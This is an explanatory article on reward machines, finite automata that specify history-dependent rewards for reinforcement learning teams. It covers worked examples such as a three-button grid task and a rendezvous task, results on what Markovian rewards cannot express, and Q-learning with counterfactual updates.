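# Reward machines for teams: specifying cooperative tasks for learning agents with finite automata

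## What is a reward machine, and how does it describe a team's task?

A reward machine is a finite automaton that determines how much reward a learning agent receives. The automaton has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another as events happen in the agent's environment. Each move has a reward, which is often zero. Because the current state depends on what happened earlier, a designer can use a reward machine to reward a sequence such as "collect the coffee, then bring it to the office". Researchers first used reward machines for single agents and later for teams, whose members work on one task and share one reward.

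Reward machines are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Agents cannot perceive reward in the world, so someone has to program it, as *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out. If that person makes a mistake, the reward may express a different goal from the one they intended. This is called misspecification, and an agent trained on a misspecified reward learns to pursue the goal the reward expresses. A reward machine turns the reward into a diagram that people can inspect and test on example sequences. This raises the question of which mistakes the diagram prevents or exposes, and which it leaves in place.

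### Reward that depends on history

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. This is a model of an environment with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. At each time step the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted return, where the return from time t is

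Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

Discounting makes early reward worth more than late reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives 20 steps from now adds about 0.12 to the return, and one 40 steps from now adds about 0.015. An agent whose only reward comes at the end of a task therefore has a reason to finish quickly.

The Markov assumption is that the current state contains everything about the past that matters. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, while a non-Markovian reward also depends on earlier history that the current state does not record. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of opening a freezer door, taking something out and closing the door. The reward is due when the door closes, but a closed door may look the same whether or not the agent took anything out.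 Recording what the agent is holding might solve the problem, so whether a reward is Markovian depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. In the general case, Camacho and colleagues let the reward depend on the entire sequence of states and actions so far. The best action may then depend on that sequence too, which is more than a simple policy can handle.

### The parts of a reward machine

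A reward machine summarizes the full history in its current state. Its inputs are named high-level events, such as "yellow button pressed", rather than raw coordinates or pixels. A labelling function, which is a rule or a detector, turns environment states into events. The sequence of events in one episode is called a trace.

Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, Σ, δ, σ⟩ (they write the initial state with a different subscript):

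- U is a finite set of states.
- u₀ is the initial state.
- Σ is a finite set of events.
- δ is the transition function, which takes a state and an event and gives the next state.
- σ is the output function, which takes the old state and the new state and gives a number, the reward.

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) gives a small single-agent example. An agent in an office laid out as a grid has to fetch coffee and bring it to a certain room without breaking decorations by stepping on them. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent reaches the coffee. From u₁, reaching the room moves the machine to u₃ and gives a reward of 1. If the agent breaks a decoration on the way, the machine moves to u₂, where the agent can earn no further reward. The agent can thus enter the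 room twice in one episode, by the same last step from the same square, and receive 0 the first time and 1 the second, because the machine is in u₀ the first time and u₁ the second. An ordinary Markovian reward is the special case of a machine with a single state.

The literature uses two conventions for the machine's input. In the papers by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the machine takes in the set of all propositions that are true at each step, so a transition can carry a compound condition such as "at the room and no decoration broken". Neary and colleagues instead give the machine one event at a time. When several events happen in the same step, they pass them to the machine one after another, in no particular order. They chose this convention because it simplifies the notation for splitting up a task, and they consider the change minor, since a designer can give any combination of propositions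 its own event name. This is true, but the designer may need many names, since eight propositions allow 256 combinations. Under the single-event convention, the designer also has to make sure that the machine ends in the same state whichever of two simultaneous events comes first.

Definitions also differ in what the machine outputs. In the more general definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues, each machine state outputs a reward function over environment states and actions. They call a machine that outputs only numbers a "simple" reward machine. Neary and colleagues use only numbers and attach them to transitions. In automata theory, a machine with outputs on its transitions is called a Mealy machine.

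### Three agents and three buttons

The standard model for several agents is a cooperative Markov game. Each agent has its own local states and actions. A joint state lists every agent's local state, a joint action lists one action for each agent, and a single reward function rewards the whole team. In their lecture slides *MARL with Reward Machines*, Alechina and Logan give two reasons why this is harder than learning alone. Whether one agent's action is correct may depend on what its teammates do. All the agents are also learning at once, so the best policy for each keeps changing.

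A team reward machine encodes the whole team's task. It is formally the same kind of object as a reward machine for one agent. Alechina and Logan note that its transitions do not specify which agent or agents cause an event. If this matters, the designer has to include it in the definitions of the events.

The running example of Neary and colleagues has three agents on a 10 × 10 grid with walls. The task is complete when agent 1 reaches a goal square. A red region blocks agent 1's path, a yellow region blocks agent 2's and a green region blocks agent 3's, and an agent can cross a region only after the team has pressed the button of the same colour. One agent is enough for the yellow button or the green one. The red button works only while agents 2 and 3 stand on it together. The team therefore has to proceed in this order:

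1. Agent 1 presses the yellow button, which lets agent 2 through.
2. Agent 2 presses the green button, which lets agent 3 through.
3. Agents 2 and 3 stand on the red button at the same time.
4. Agent 1 crosses the red region and reaches the goal.

At each time step, an agent can move in one of four directions or stay where it is, and a moving agent has a 2% chance of slipping to an adjacent square instead. In *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026) reuse the map but set this chance to 20%. The difference does not affect the reward machine, though it would affect how long the task takes.

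Varricchione and colleagues start the agents at (1, 0), (5, 0) and (8, 0). Suppose agent 1 moves right while the other two stay. If it does not slip, it arrives at (2, 0), the square with the yellow button, and the labelling function outputs the event "yellow". Most steps produce no event, so the machine stays in the same state.

The machine has eight states and uses eight events. The events "yellow", "green" and "red" are for the three buttons, and "goal" is for agent 1's arrival. The other four, "2 on", "2 off", "3 on" and "3 off", are for agents 2 and 3 individually stepping onto or off the red button.

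| State | What the team has done | Events that change the state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Nothing yet | yellow → u₁ |
| u₁ | Pressed yellow | green → u₂ |
| u₂ | Pressed yellow and green; nobody is on red | 2 on → u₃; 3 on → u₄ |
| u₃ | Agent 2 is alone on red | 3 on → u₅; 2 off → u₂ |
| u₄ | Agent 3 is alone on red | 2 on → u₅; 3 off → u₂ |
| u₅ | Both agents are on red | red → u₆; 2 off → u₄; 3 off → u₃ |
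| u₆ | Activated the red button | goal → u₇, with reward 1 |
| u₇ | Finished the task | none |

Every transition outputs a reward of 0 except the last. Neary and colleagues use only machines of this type, which they call task completion reward machines. Such a machine outputs a reward of 1 when it enters a final state and 0 otherwise, and it has no transitions out of a final state. An event that the table does not list for the current state has no effect. If "goal" occurred in u₁, for example, the machine would stay in u₁ and output a reward of 0.

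Neary and colleagues give one trace that completes the task and one that does not. The successful trace is yellow, green, 2 on, 3 on, red, goal. It takes the machine through u₁, u₂, u₃, u₅ and u₆ to u₇, with a reward of 0 for each of the first five events and 1 for the last. The unsuccessful trace is yellow, green, 2 on. It contains no mistakes, but it earns 0 because it stops in u₃, which is not a final state.

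Other traces can be checked against the table. Deleting agent 2's step onto the red button from the successful trace leaves yellow, green, 3 on, red, goal. The machine reaches u₄, where neither "red" nor "goal" changes its state, so the team earns 0. If agent 2 instead steps onto the button, slips off and comes back, the trace is yellow, green, 2 on, 3 on, 2 off, 2 on, red, goal. The machine goes from u₅ to u₄, returns to u₅ and continues to u₇, so the team still earns 1. The detour only delays the reward, and the discount factor penalises that delay.

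States u₂ to u₅ form a diamond, with one path for when agent 2 arrives first and another for when agent 3 does. If both agents step onto the button in the same time step, the labelling function outputs two events, and the machine reaches u₅ whichever event it processes first, which meets the requirement that the order of simultaneous events should not matter. Neary and colleagues also let the labelling function take the machine's state as an input, so it outputs "red" only when both agents are on the button and the machine is already in u₅.

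A shorter machine without the diamond, with only the transitions yellow, green, red and goal, would reward the same episodes, provided the red button needs two agents. Even a Markovian reward of 1 for agent 1's arrival would work, because the coloured regions prevent agent 1 from arriving early. In this example, the automaton mostly describes an order that the map already enforces, but it makes the stages of the task explicit, which helps with learning and with dividing the work.

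The same paper's rendezvous task relies more on the automaton. The agents must first all occupy a meeting point at the same time, and then go to separate goal squares. No wall prevents an agent from skipping the meeting. Once the agents are on their goal squares, a reward based only on their current positions cannot distinguish a team that met from one that did not. A reward machine can, because it changes state when the agents meet.

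The buttons task also shows that the goal depends on how events are defined, which the diagram doesn't show. Neary and colleagues define the event "goal" as agent 1 reaching the goal square, while Varricchione and colleagues describe the corresponding proposition as true if an agent is on that square. On a map where agent 2 could get there first, the same automaton would reward different outcomes under the two definitions.

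### Combining the environment and the automaton

Standard learning algorithms expect a Markovian reward. To give them one, the designer treats the pair (s, u) as the state, where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the reward machine. If p is the original transition probability and L is the labelling function, the probability of moving from one pair to another is

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

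The environment moves at random from s to s′, as before. The labelling function then determines which events occurred, and δ determines the machine's next state. The reward depends on the machine's transition, and the current pair of environment and machine states, the action and the next pair determine that transition. The reward is therefore Markovian over the larger set of states formed by these pairs.

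Toro Icarte and colleagues observed in 2018 that any policy over these pairs earns the same expected reward in the enlarged process as in the original environment with the reward machine attached. An algorithm that provably finds an optimal policy for ordinary Markov decision processes will therefore also find one here. The agent only needs to know the machine's current state instead of remembering its whole history.

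Varricchione and colleagues define the equivalent for teams, a Markov game with a reward machine, in which s is the joint state and a is the joint action. If agent 1 is at the edge of the red region, it should wait when the machine is in u₂ and go ahead when the machine is in u₆, even if all three agents are in the same positions in both cases. The agents' positions also don't determine which moves are possible, because that depends on which regions are open. The machine's state determines which are open. Only yellow is open in u₁, yellow and green are open from u₂ to u₅, and all three are open in u₆. Any learner needs this information in some form. When Neary and colleagues compared their method with learners that had no reward machine, they gave those learners extra memory of which buttons the team had already pressed.

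Adding the machine's state enlarges the problem much less than adding agents does. Three agents on 100 squares have at most one million joint positions, and a machine with eight states raises this to at most eight million combinations of position and machine state. With five actions each, the three agents also have 125 joint actions. Each additional teammate multiplies the number of joint positions by up to 100 and the number of joint actions by five.

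### From temporal logic to teams

The idea of enlarging the state to capture history is older than reward machines. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, argued that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, and that a Markov decision process can represent such rewards if its states contain enough history. Because designing those states by hand is often difficult, they proposed that the designer write the desired behaviour as formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Their algorithm then constructs an equivalent process with Markovian rewards.

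Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 for a somewhat different reason. Programmers usually write the reward function and give it to the agent as a black box, so the agent has to learn by trial and error what the programmer already knew. An agent with access to the automaton can learn faster by using its structure, such as the fact that fetching coffee comes before delivering it. Camacho and colleagues then proposed reward machines as a common format into which software could translate goals from several formal languages, including temporal logics.

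Neary and colleagues applied reward machines to cooperative teams. If one central controller chose every action in the combined process above, the number of joint states and actions would grow exponentially with the number of agents, and the controller would have to communicate with every agent at every step. To avoid this, they assign each agent a local event set, the events it can observe. In the buttons task, agent 1's set contains yellow, red and goal. It leaves out the green button and teammates stepping on and off the red button, which concern only the other agents. A method called projection then turns the team reward machine into a smaller local reward machine for each agent, although not every choice of event sets gives local tasks that together amount to the original task.

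## What can a finite-state reward express that a Markovian reward cannot?

In the rendezvous task, the agents have to stand on a meeting square at the same time and then go to separate goals. A small version with two agents shows why a reward for this task cannot depend on their positions alone. Five squares lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5. Agent 1 starts on square 1 and agent 2 on square 5. They have to meet on square 3 and then return to their starting squares, which are also their goals. At each step, an agent moves one square or stays put. The notation (2, 4) means that agent 1 is on square 2 and agent 2 is on square 4.

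Compare a history in which the agents meet with one in which they wait instead:

- Meeting: (1, 5) → (2, 4) → (3, 3) → (2, 4) → (1, 5)
- No meeting: (1, 5) → (2, 4) → (2, 4) → (2, 4) → (1, 5)

Both runs end with the agents stepping outwards from (2, 4) to (1, 5). A Markovian reward over positions depends only on this transition, so the team gets the same final reward whether or not the agents had met. A reward machine needs only three states to distinguish the runs. It moves from u₀ to u₁ when the agents meet, and from u₁ to u₂, with a reward of 1, when both are back on their goals.

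### Rewarding the meeting itself

The designer could instead reward the meeting when it happens, since the position (3, 3) shows that the agents are together. The history with the meeting would then have the higher return. To see what goes wrong, suppose the team steps to (2, 4), has two chances to meet, and then goes home. At each chance it either steps to (3, 3) and back or waits for two steps. That gives four possible histories of six steps each. Under a Markovian reward, what the team earns during one chance does not depend on what it did during the other, so the returns satisfy

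G(first chance only) + G(second chance only) = G(both) + G(neither).

The intended task gives the same return to all three histories with a meeting, because the team finishes at the same step in each, and it gives 0 to the history without one. No Markovian reward over positions can do this, because the left side of the equation would be twice the return for finishing, while the right side would equal that return. The equation also implies that if the designer adds a bonus that makes meeting only at the first chance earn more than not meeting at all, then meeting twice must earn more than meeting only at the second chance.

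This extra reward can keep the team from doing the task as intended. Suppose that arriving at (3, 3) earns a bonus b, that arriving home earns 1 and ends the episode, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. From (2, 4), going straight home earns 1. Moving back and forth between (2, 4) and (3, 3) forever earns b(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …), which is b/0.19. If b is greater than 0.19, the team does best by repeating the meeting forever. If b is less than 0.19, it does best by skipping the meeting. At exactly 0.19, the two are equally good. So no value of b makes the team prefer to meet once and then go home.

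### Memory in the reward and memory in the policy

The reward calculation and the agents' choice of actions may each need memory here. The fastest solution passes through (2, 4) twice, and the agents have to move inwards the first time and outwards the second. A policy based only on positions cannot do this reliably, because it has to treat both visits alike.

Such a policy can still complete the task if agent 2 waits one step at the start. The team then goes (1, 5) → (2, 5) → (3, 4) → (3, 3) → (2, 4) → (1, 5), and it never needs two different actions in the same position. This takes five steps instead of four, which lowers the discounted value of the final reward from 0.73 to 0.66. The reward still needs memory to distinguish this team from one that came home without meeting.

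In the buttons task, by contrast, the reward needs no memory, but the agents need to know which regions are open. The state of a reward machine can provide both memory for the reward and information for the agents.

A designer can reward the five-step solution without any memory. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) points out that any deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal under a reward of +1 for the action that policy would choose and −1 for every other action. But the designer must then work out the right action for every position in advance, which is what the agents were supposed to learn. Whether a Markovian reward can express a task therefore depends on how the task is defined.

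### Three definitions of a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task that a designer has in mind from the reward that the designer writes down. They consider three forms that the task could take:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** In the strict version, a reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies are optimal and every other policy is worse. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as they are all close to optimal and better than every other policy.
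- **An ordering of policies.** The designer might class some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave others unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.** This can cover a task such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

For each form, they prove that some environment and task exist for which no Markovian reward works. Their main counterexample has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. The argument is easiest to follow if the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in s₀, and let y₁ and y₂ be the rewards in s₁. A policy that chooses action i in s₀ and action j in s₁ has the value

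V(i, j) = (xᵢ + γyⱼ) / (1 − γ²).

So V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2), because each side contains all four rewards once. If both acceptable policies have the value v, the values of the two unacceptable ones add up to 2v, so at least one of them has a value of at least v. No choice of the four rewards avoids this, and Abel and colleagues found that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor doesn't either.

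A reward machine can express this task by recording the action in s₀ and giving a reward if the action in s₁ is different. This requires a labelling function whose labels identify actions, which the definition by Camacho and colleagues allows.

The equation has the same form as the one for the rendezvous example with two chances to meet, but in that example three of the four histories are acceptable. Abel and colleagues show that a set of three acceptable policies out of four can fail the strict test and pass the looser one. In the rendezvous example, the looser test would accept a reward that ranks the history without a meeting last, even though it also gives extra reward for meeting twice.

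They also give a more natural example, an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state contains only the agent's coordinates, no Markovian reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others. An automaton can record the first direction and reward the agent for keeping to it.

A reward machine's memory does not help with another of their counterexamples, in which an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce the same traces, so a reward machine must also give them the same value.

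To estimate how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, usually one with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markovian rewards could not express some of the sets, and they could express a smaller share as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that the counterexamples are not isolated, but it is weaker evidence of how often Markovian rewards fail to express real tasks, since designers do not choose acceptable policies at random.

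### Finding a Markovian reward if one exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable Markovian reward or establish that there is none. For the strict version of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
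3. Treat the reward for each state and action as an unknown. The value of a policy is the sum of these rewards multiplied by the expected visits, so it is linear in the unknowns.
4. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value and to beat every fringe policy by at least ε, and use linear programming to make ε as large as possible.

If the largest ε is positive, the solution is a reward that expresses the task. Otherwise, no such reward exists. Comparing against the fringe is enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any unacceptable policy into an optimal one. If the optimal policies are all acceptable, this series must include a fringe policy, so the original policy is worse than a fringe policy, which is worse than the acceptable ones.

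The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the rewards can be any numbers. If they are restricted to a limited set of values, such as 0 and 1, finding rewards that produce a given ordering of policies becomes NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the algorithms to detect when the state representation may be insufficient for the task. A designer who ran one on the rendezvous task could learn before training that positions alone are not enough. But the test requires the transition probabilities and an explicit list of acceptable policies. Two agents on a grid of 100 squares have 10,000 joint positions and, with five actions each, 25 joint actions, so there are 25^10,000 deterministic joint policies. A designer can describe the task far more briefly as a sequence of events.

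Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable Markovian reward in each of several environments but no single Markovian reward that works in all of them.

### Trade-offs, risk and what could have happened

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a task as an ordering of all policies. Training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The paper shows when Markovian rewards can express tasks from three families. An automaton's memory would help with some of these tasks but not others.

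In a multi-objective task, the agent has several reward functions and a rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can express such a task only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes giving one objective strict priority over another, maximising the worst-performing objective, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum.

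Memory does not remove the restrictions that come from maximizing expected return. Suppose a team can deliver one parcel per episode, to customer A or customer B, and the designer wants the smaller of the two customers' expected deliveries to be as large as possible. Always serving the same customer scores 0, while tossing a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose the customer scores 0.5. But under any reward that depends on what happens in an episode, with or without memory, the coin-tossing policy's expected return is the average of the returns from always serving A and always serving B. It therefore cannot beat both, and if those two returns are equal, all three policies tie.

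A related goal is for both customers to get a parcel within each episode if the team can make two deliveries. A reward machine can express this by recording who has received a parcel and giving the reward only when both have. The designer has to decide which goal is intended, since the instruction "treat the customers equally" fits both.

In a risk-sensitive task, the agent should avoid gambles even when they have a higher average reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a reliable reward of 5 and a 50% chance of 11, which has an expected value of 5.5. Economists model caution with a concave utility function, under which each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that Markovian rewards cannot be made cautious in this way if the discount factor is at least 0.5, because when two such rewards rank all trajectories the same way, their returns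 differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. If some sequences are impossible in a given environment, the designer may be able to build in caution, but this takes detailed knowledge of that environment.

A reward machine's memory can make an agent risk-averse if the total reward has finitely many possible values. Suppose the agent collects whole points, at most 11 per episode. A machine with 12 states can record the total and, each time it rises, output the increase in its square root. Without discounting, the reliable option of 5 points then earns √5, or about 2.24, while the gamble, a 50% chance of 11 points, earns an average of half of √11, or about 1.66. If the total can take infinitely many values, a finite machine can only approximate this.

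Modal tasks depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. For example, an agent may be told to stay able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever goes back. Skalse and Abate show that for any given environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly, but no single one does so in every environment unless the modal part makes no real difference to the ranking.

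An automaton's memory helps little with modal tasks, because a trace records what happened, not what was possible. The designer could define an event such as "the way back is blocked", but would have to know which situations block it, and the definition could be wrong on another map. Skalse and Abate argue that modal instructions are useful exactly when the environment may change, for instance when an agent trains in an imperfect simulation and then must work in the real world.

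### Does adding memory to the state make every reward Markovian?

These results assume a fixed state. If the state contained the whole history, every history-based reward would be Markovian. Abel and colleagues consider this objection and reply that they take the state and actions as given. They also doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so quickly with length.

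The objection is correct, and reward machines rely on it by adding memory to the state. The practical question is how much memory to add. In the five-square rendezvous, each agent has up to three moves, so the team has up to nine joint moves per step and about 3.5 billion sequences after ten steps. If each sequence were a separate state, the agents would never return to an earlier state, and what they learned in one would help little in another. The reward machine records only whether the team has met and finished. Its three states and the 25 joint positions give 75 combinations.

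Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe precisely what a Markovian reward requires. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling and colleagues represent a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. They start from four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in their theory of rational choice:

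- **Completeness:** for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** the preferences do not run in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a goal meets these conditions, every history has a numerical utility, and the reward for each step can be the change in utility that the step produces. This reward may depend on the whole history. For a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. They prove that, when the discount factor may vary from step to step, a Markovian reward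 can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions.

Under the fifth condition, past events can weaken a preference about the future but never reverse it. The rendezvous task violates this because a team at (2, 4) should go straight home if it has already met, but move inwards first if it has not. The counterexample with two states and two actions also violates it, because the right action in one state depends on the action in the other. If the designer adds whether the team has met to the state, the situations before and after the meeting become different states, and the preferences no longer conflict.

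A reward machine's memory does not help if a goal violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. For example, a designer may have no view on how much speed would justify a given risk to a bystander. A reward machine also outputs a single number, so the designer still has to settle the trade-off, and nobody can tell from the automaton whether the number reflects a considered judgement or a guess.

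### Flags, recurrent networks and automata

The simplest way to add memory is with hand-made flags, such as those Neary and colleagues gave to the learners without a reward machine. In the rendezvous task, the flags recorded whether the meeting had happened and whether each agent had reached its goal. Without them, the comparison with the reward-machine learners would mostly have shown that a team cannot learn a task whose stages it cannot distinguish.

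Flags with fixed rules for switching them on and off form an automaton with up to 2ᵏ states for k yes-or-no flags, so they can store the same information as a reward machine. A reward machine, however, puts the rules that change the memory and the rewards that depend on it in one explicit object. If the flags are scattered through a program, the designer may update a flag correctly but attach the reward to the wrong combination of flags. The explicit form also gives a learning algorithm access to the transitions.

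A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers from each step to the next, and training determines how the network updates them. The designer does not have to decide in advance what the network should remember, which is useful when the relevant facts are unknown or hard to name. But the network has to learn from experience what to store, and its numbers are much harder to check than a state labelled "the agents have met".

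A recurrent network in the policy also does not correct the reward, because memory can only help the agents pursue the goal that the reward expresses. If the rendezvous team earns 1 for arriving home whether or not its members met, the agents will learn to skip the meeting even with perfect memory.

Rewards based on history are harder to handle when agents see only part of the environment. *Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information* (2022) gives a counterexample showing that methods for fully observed environments lose their guarantee of optimal behaviour when extended naively to this setting, and it proposes an extension that restores the guarantee. Teams can face this problem because each agent may see only its own position. An agent waiting on the meeting square may not know whether its teammate has arrived, so it has to be told when the machine changes state.

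### What finite memory cannot record

Camacho and colleagues relate the fixed number of states in a reward machine to a classical result about automata. A formal language is a set of sequences, such as all the traces that complete a task, and finite automata recognise exactly the regular languages, which are those that regular expressions can describe. If a reward depends only on which events have occurred and in what order, a reward machine can produce it when the traces that earn each amount form a regular language.

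Regular languages can express sequences, alternatives, repetition and counting up to a fixed limit, but not counting without a limit. Suppose a team collects some parcels and then has to deliver exactly as many as it collected. For any machine with n states, there are two different numbers i and j between 0 and n such that the machine is in the same state after i pickups as after j. It then gives the same reward after i deliveries in both cases, although the task is complete only if the team collected i parcels. If the team can hold at most 20 parcels, 21 states are enough to record how many it is holding. The machine doesn't need to count at all if the environment's state already includes the load and the machine's rewards may depend on it.

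Even a finite machine can be too large to write down or check. Recording which of ten agents have reached their goals takes 1,024 states, one for each combination. Combining goals can also multiply the number of states. Camacho and colleagues show that a machine for several goals needs at most as many states as the product of the sizes of the separate automata. For ten goals with four states each, that limit is just over a million, though many combinations may never occur.

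### Goals without an end

A finite trace can settle some goals about an infinite future. An automaton can detect that "never touch the alarm" has failed at the first touch, and that "eventually meet" has succeeded at the first meeting. But no finite trace settles the goal "keep meeting forever", because whatever the team has done so far, it could still go on meeting forever or stop. The task completion machines of Neary and colleagues therefore have no point at which they could give the reward for this goal. A machine could instead reward every meeting, but with discounting this would favour early and frequent meetings over meetings that never stop.

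In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) identify a more general limit. They compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by which orderings of policies each can produce. They prove that with a reward machine and discounting, a tiny change to a policy always leads to a tiny change in its value. Linear temporal logic, a language for saying that something holds "always" or "eventually" in an infinite sequence, does not have this property.

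Suppose the goal is never to touch the alarm, and a policy touches it with probability p at every step. If p is 0, the agent is certain to satisfy the goal. If p is 0.001, it will eventually touch the alarm with probability 1, so its chance of satisfying the goal is 0. A reward machine that outputs −1 at the first touch, with a discount factor of 0.9, gives these policies values of 0 and about −0.01. Under temporal logic, all policies with p above 0 fail equally, and no reward machine can reproduce this ranking. The machine still ranks perfect avoidance first, so an agent that finds the exact optimum behaves as intended. But an agent that falls slightly short may lose almost no reward even though it is certain to fail eventually.

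Temporal logic has limits too, because a formula is either true or false of a trajectory. In a deterministic environment, it therefore cannot rank three deterministic policies as good, better and best. A reward machine can, by giving them different amounts of reward. The long-run average reward, another option in the comparison, does not count anything that happens only in an initial, finite period, such as a team's single meeting at the start.

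Subramani and colleagues find that reward machines can express everything that Markovian rewards can. But reward machines, temporal logic, average reward and two other methods can each produce orderings that none of the others can. One of those two also rewards features of the agent's action probabilities, such as how unpredictable its actions are. The other applies a function to the expected return, so it can express a goal such as reaching an outcome with at least 50% probability, with no credit for exceeding that. More expressive formalisms exist, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those at the top of their ranking are tractable to optimise in general.

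Subramani and colleagues make two assumptions that affect what their ranking means for teams. They assume that reward machines can read every state and action directly. Most reward machines for teams read only named events, so they can express no more than the machines in the ranking and may express less. They also compare only policies that choose actions based on the environment's current state. Agents that use reward machines usually observe the machine's state as well, and Subramani and colleagues note that many of their results, but not all, carry over to policies that depend on history.

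## How does a team learn when all its agents are paid by the completion of one task?

A task completion reward machine outputs zero until the team finishes the task. The agents therefore have to complete a long sequence of correct steps by chance before they get any feedback, and even then they can't tell which steps, or which agents, led to the reward. A learning algorithm that has access to the machine's transitions learns more from each step than it could from the reward alone.

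### A value table for each machine state

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of values. The entry q(s, a) estimates the discounted return the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the state and action just used towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

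Q-learning for reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps a separate table qᵤ for each machine state u. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, while the machine moves from u to u′ and outputs the reward r. The update is

qᵤ(s, a) ← (1 − α) qᵤ(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ qᵤ′(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. If u′ is a final state, nothing follows it, so the γ term is zero.

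The algorithm then reuses the same step to update the table of every other machine state, which is called a counterfactual update. For each of these states, it uses the machine's rules to look up where the machine would have gone and what reward it would have output.

The five-square rendezvous gives a small example. One learner controls both agents, all entries start at 0, and the settings are those of Neary and colleagues, α = 0.8 and γ = 0.9. The team is at (2, 4), has not met yet, and steps outwards to (1, 5). The machine stays in u₀ and outputs 0, so the entry in the table for u₀ stays at 0. Had the machine been in u₁, the same step would have completed the task. The algorithm therefore also updates the table for u₁:

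q₁((2, 4), outwards) ← 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

The team now has an estimate for the last step of the task, although it has never reached the stage where that step counts.

Later the team does meet and then steps from (3, 3) back to (2, 4) with the machine in u₁. The entry for that step becomes 0.8 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.576. The next time the team moves inwards from (2, 4) in u₀, the machine changes to u₁, so the update uses the table for u₁ and sets q₀((2, 4), inwards) to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.576, or about 0.41. Repeated updates bring this entry closer to its correct value of 0.81. At (2, 4), moving inwards eventually has the highest value in the table for u₀, while moving outwards has the highest value in the table for u₁.

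Counterfactual updates are valid because the machine only reads events and does not affect how the agents move, so the step from s to s′ was equally likely whatever state the machine was in. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that the method converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

That argument fails if the environment behaves differently at different stages and s does not record the difference. In the buttons task, if s contained only positions, then when agent 1 crossed the red region in u₆, the estimate for crossing in u₂ would also rise, even though the region is still closed in u₂. The designer has to either record in s which regions are open or skip the updates that describe impossible moves.

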